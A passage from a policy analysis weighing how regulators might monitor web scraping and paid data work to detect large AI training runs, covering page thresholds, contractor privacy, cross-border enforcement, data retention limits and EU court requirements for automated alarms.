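None of these rulings prevents a network company from reporting how many pages GPTBot fetched last month. A total that no one can trace to a person is not personal data, but the company needs a legal basis to calculate it from its logs.

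### Harmless collectors

According to *The Great Scrape*, search engines have crawled the web since the 1990s, and market researchers, price monitors and archives soon followed. Researchers and journalists scrape pages to investigate companies and governments. *The AI data scraping challenge*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, lists environmental analysis and research on opioid deaths as other uses of scraping, and adds that text in more languages could make AI more useful in Africa.

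A wrong flag would harm some of these groups more than others. Google has lawyers who can answer a regulator's letter in an afternoon. A reporter scraping a ministry's contracts may have to reveal an unpublished story to the government it is about. Some researchers would drop a project rather than explain it to an official, and no one would count the abandoned studies.

A threshold based on the number of distinct pages would exclude most of them from monitoring. Suppose the monitor ignored any operator that collected fewer than 100 million distinct pages a month. A newcomer needs at least 6.6 billion pages for a 10²⁵ FLOP run under the 20:1 rule, so collecting them while staying below the threshold would take at least five and a half years. An academic project with 10 million posts would be at a tenth of the limit.

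The threshold counts pages rather than requests, which matters for firms that check the same pages repeatedly. A price-comparison firm that checks 2 million product pages every hour makes more than 1.4 billion requests a month, but it collects the same 2 million pages each time.

Common Crawl, with 2.14 billion pages in August 2026, and any general search engine would be far above the threshold. Their operators could register once, confirm their purpose each year and receive no further letters unless their collection changed sharply. Exempting archives completely would be a mistake, because developers can train on what archives collect. An archive could report how many complete copies it had sent out, without naming the recipients.

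Some exemptions that make sense for telephone companies would not work here. In the debate over retention, Microsoft suggested that the EU might have to exempt small firms and those that serve only other businesses. Scraping and proxy services sell to businesses, so the second exemption would cover some of the companies whose client records matter most. An exemption based on staff numbers would also cover a small start-up with a very large crawler. An operator could evade a page threshold by dividing a crawl among many names, so the rule would have to add up everything that one company collects or commissions.

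### The people who do paid data work

Monitoring paid data work puts a different group's privacy at risk, the contractors who do the work. A vendor such as Mercor needs its contractors' names, bank details and work histories. Some vendors also keep recorded interviews and logs of workers' screen activity. If a regulator copied these files, thieves would have a second place to steal them from, and Mercor's security breach in March 2026 shows that the vendors' own copies are already at risk.

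A threshold report needs only the customer, the subject, the number of tasks, the dates and the price to show that a developer is buying data to train a model in a new skill. For household video, the number of homes and hours recorded would be enough, without any footage of the families.

Leaving out names may not hide people's identities when the group is small. If a report says that a vendor hired four specialists in one family of viruses, people in the field could probably guess who they are, and so could a foreign intelligence service that wanted to recruit them. The vendor could instead report a range, such as "fewer than 20", and an official who needed to question the experts could contact them through the vendor.

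Workers also need protection from other uses of the reports. Some depend on several short contracts at once and would have good reason to fear a database that tax or immigration officials could search. De Mello Barreto suggests that the law should ban using records of AI use for anything except preventing catastrophic harm, and should let people sue if someone misuses their data. Both rules would suit records of data work. Workers who tell a regulator about a worrying project should have legal protection too, because they may otherwise lose their income under a confidentiality agreement.

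### Staff, borders and dependence on a few companies

No one appears to have published a budget for monitoring data collection. The nearest comparison is the retention of telephone and internet records. In June 2025, two industry bodies, Connect Europe and the GSMA, told the European Commission that long-term retention was a financial burden and asked for compensation. González Vidal and Mildebrath describe the submission but give no amount.

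The work involved is easier to describe than its cost. With aggregate reports, a regulator would handle a few figures a month for each crawler, which a statistician and a network engineer could check on ordinary computers. Staff would spend most of their time questioning the organisations they identified from the figures, and investigators would also need a lawyer for each demand for records. Even a small team would be a noticeable expense for the EU's thinly staffed AI Office. Bulk inspection would require storage on the scale calculated above, and engineers at every large internet provider.

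Every design that depends on legal orders is less effective against foreign collectors. A regulator can count the requests that reach websites in its own country, wherever they come from, but it can't make a company abroad explain them. Laws on scraping also differ, and *The AI data scraping challenge* describes Japan, Israel and Singapore as comparatively permissive. A foreign authority may therefore see no reason to help with an enquiry into scraping that is legal in its own country.

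Even within the EU, an investigator may run out of time. Authorities can issue a "quick freeze" order requiring a company to preserve records it already holds. According to *Renewed debate on a future EU data retention framework* (Mildebrath and González Vidal, 2026), such an order lasts 30 days in Slovenia, extendable once to 60, and 90 days in Spain, extendable by another 90, while Austria allows 12 months. An EU regulation that became applicable on 18 August 2026 lets authorities directly order a provider in another member state to preserve or produce evidence. But it covers criminal proceedings, so an AI regulator could not use it merely to learn a company's plans.

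A monitor would also depend on a few private companies, chiefly Cloudflare, Google and the model providers. Each has a commercial interest in the result and can change its definitions or stop keeping the data. For example, Google moved its location records onto users' own devices in July 2025. This improved privacy, but Google says it can no longer answer geofence warrants for those records.

A law could set fixed definitions and let an independent auditor recalculate a sample of the counts from the original logs. Requiring the same figures from a second network company would show whether a surge was real or due to one company's relabelling. This comparison would not help with distillation, where the provider under attack may be the only company with a log.

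### Whether the warning is worth it

De Mello Barreto argues that governments should be willing to adopt carefully designed oversight. Companies already monitor their users and decide for themselves what to tell the authorities, and he thinks clear legal limits could protect privacy better than these informal arrangements do. Oversight of scraping could also protect privacy. Clearview AI collected more than three billion images for a face-recognition system and operated in secret until a New York Times journalist exposed it. A monitor that had detected the collection earlier could have protected the people in those photographs.

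Some supporters would argue that if a model could help someone kill millions of people, even a small chance of early warning might outweigh a large loss of privacy. This argument depends on how much extra warning the extra intrusion provides. Bulk inspection would still miss a developer that trains on data it already holds, and a newcomer's download of an archive would look like any other large transfer. The argument is therefore much stronger for reports on computing, or for guarding collections of dangerous biological data, than for recording everyone's browsing.

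Experience with police data gives supporters limited evidence. Mildebrath and González Vidal write that robust figures on the effectiveness of data retention are scarce or absent, and that police forces surveyed in 2020 could not say in how many cases the data had been decisive. In *Škoberne v. Slovenia* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that tracing communications can be of considerable importance to policing, but acknowledged that no empirical data had demonstrated this.

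The best evidence for data retention is a 2026 academic study of 11 EU countries between 2000 and 2019. It found that crime fell significantly after a country introduced retention, though only after at least a year. The fall seemed to come from people feeling watched, since arrests and prosecutions did not explain it. This deterrent effect would defeat an early warning, because a developer that felt watched could switch from crawling to archives or proxies, and the regulator would lose the signal while the training run went ahead.

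Among the technical remedies, aggregation protects privacy the most and weakens the warning the least, but only for crawlers that identify themselves. Short retention also weakens the warning only slightly. A network company could delete detailed logs after 30 days and keep the daily counts, which contain no personal data, for years. If the counts raised an alarm, a freeze order would preserve the remaining logs. A slow build-up might take eight months to trigger the alarm. The early logs would be gone by then, but the crawler would still be running, and its latest requests would identify it as well as its first ones. The approach would fail against a collector that finished before anyone looked at the counts. In police work, most requests are for recent data. In figures from 2011, about 70 per cent of the data investigators requested was no more than three months old.

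Independent oversight needs detailed rules. For automated analysis of traffic data, the Court of Justice requires a time limit, public information about the analysis, review of the decision to use it, fixed criteria that officials re-examine regularly, and a human check of every positive result. A CUSUM with a published limit could meet the requirement for fixed criteria, but a program that kept adjusting its own criteria could not. The Belgian law shows the problem with leaving the details to companies, so a law on monitoring crawlers should specify which fields companies may keep and for how many days.

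In its 2024 ruling the Court also required regular outside reviews of how effectively and reliably the French system detected offences. A similar review of an AI monitor could count the alarms that led officials to a large training run they did not already know about. If no alarm had done so after a few years, the legislature could let the scheme expire.
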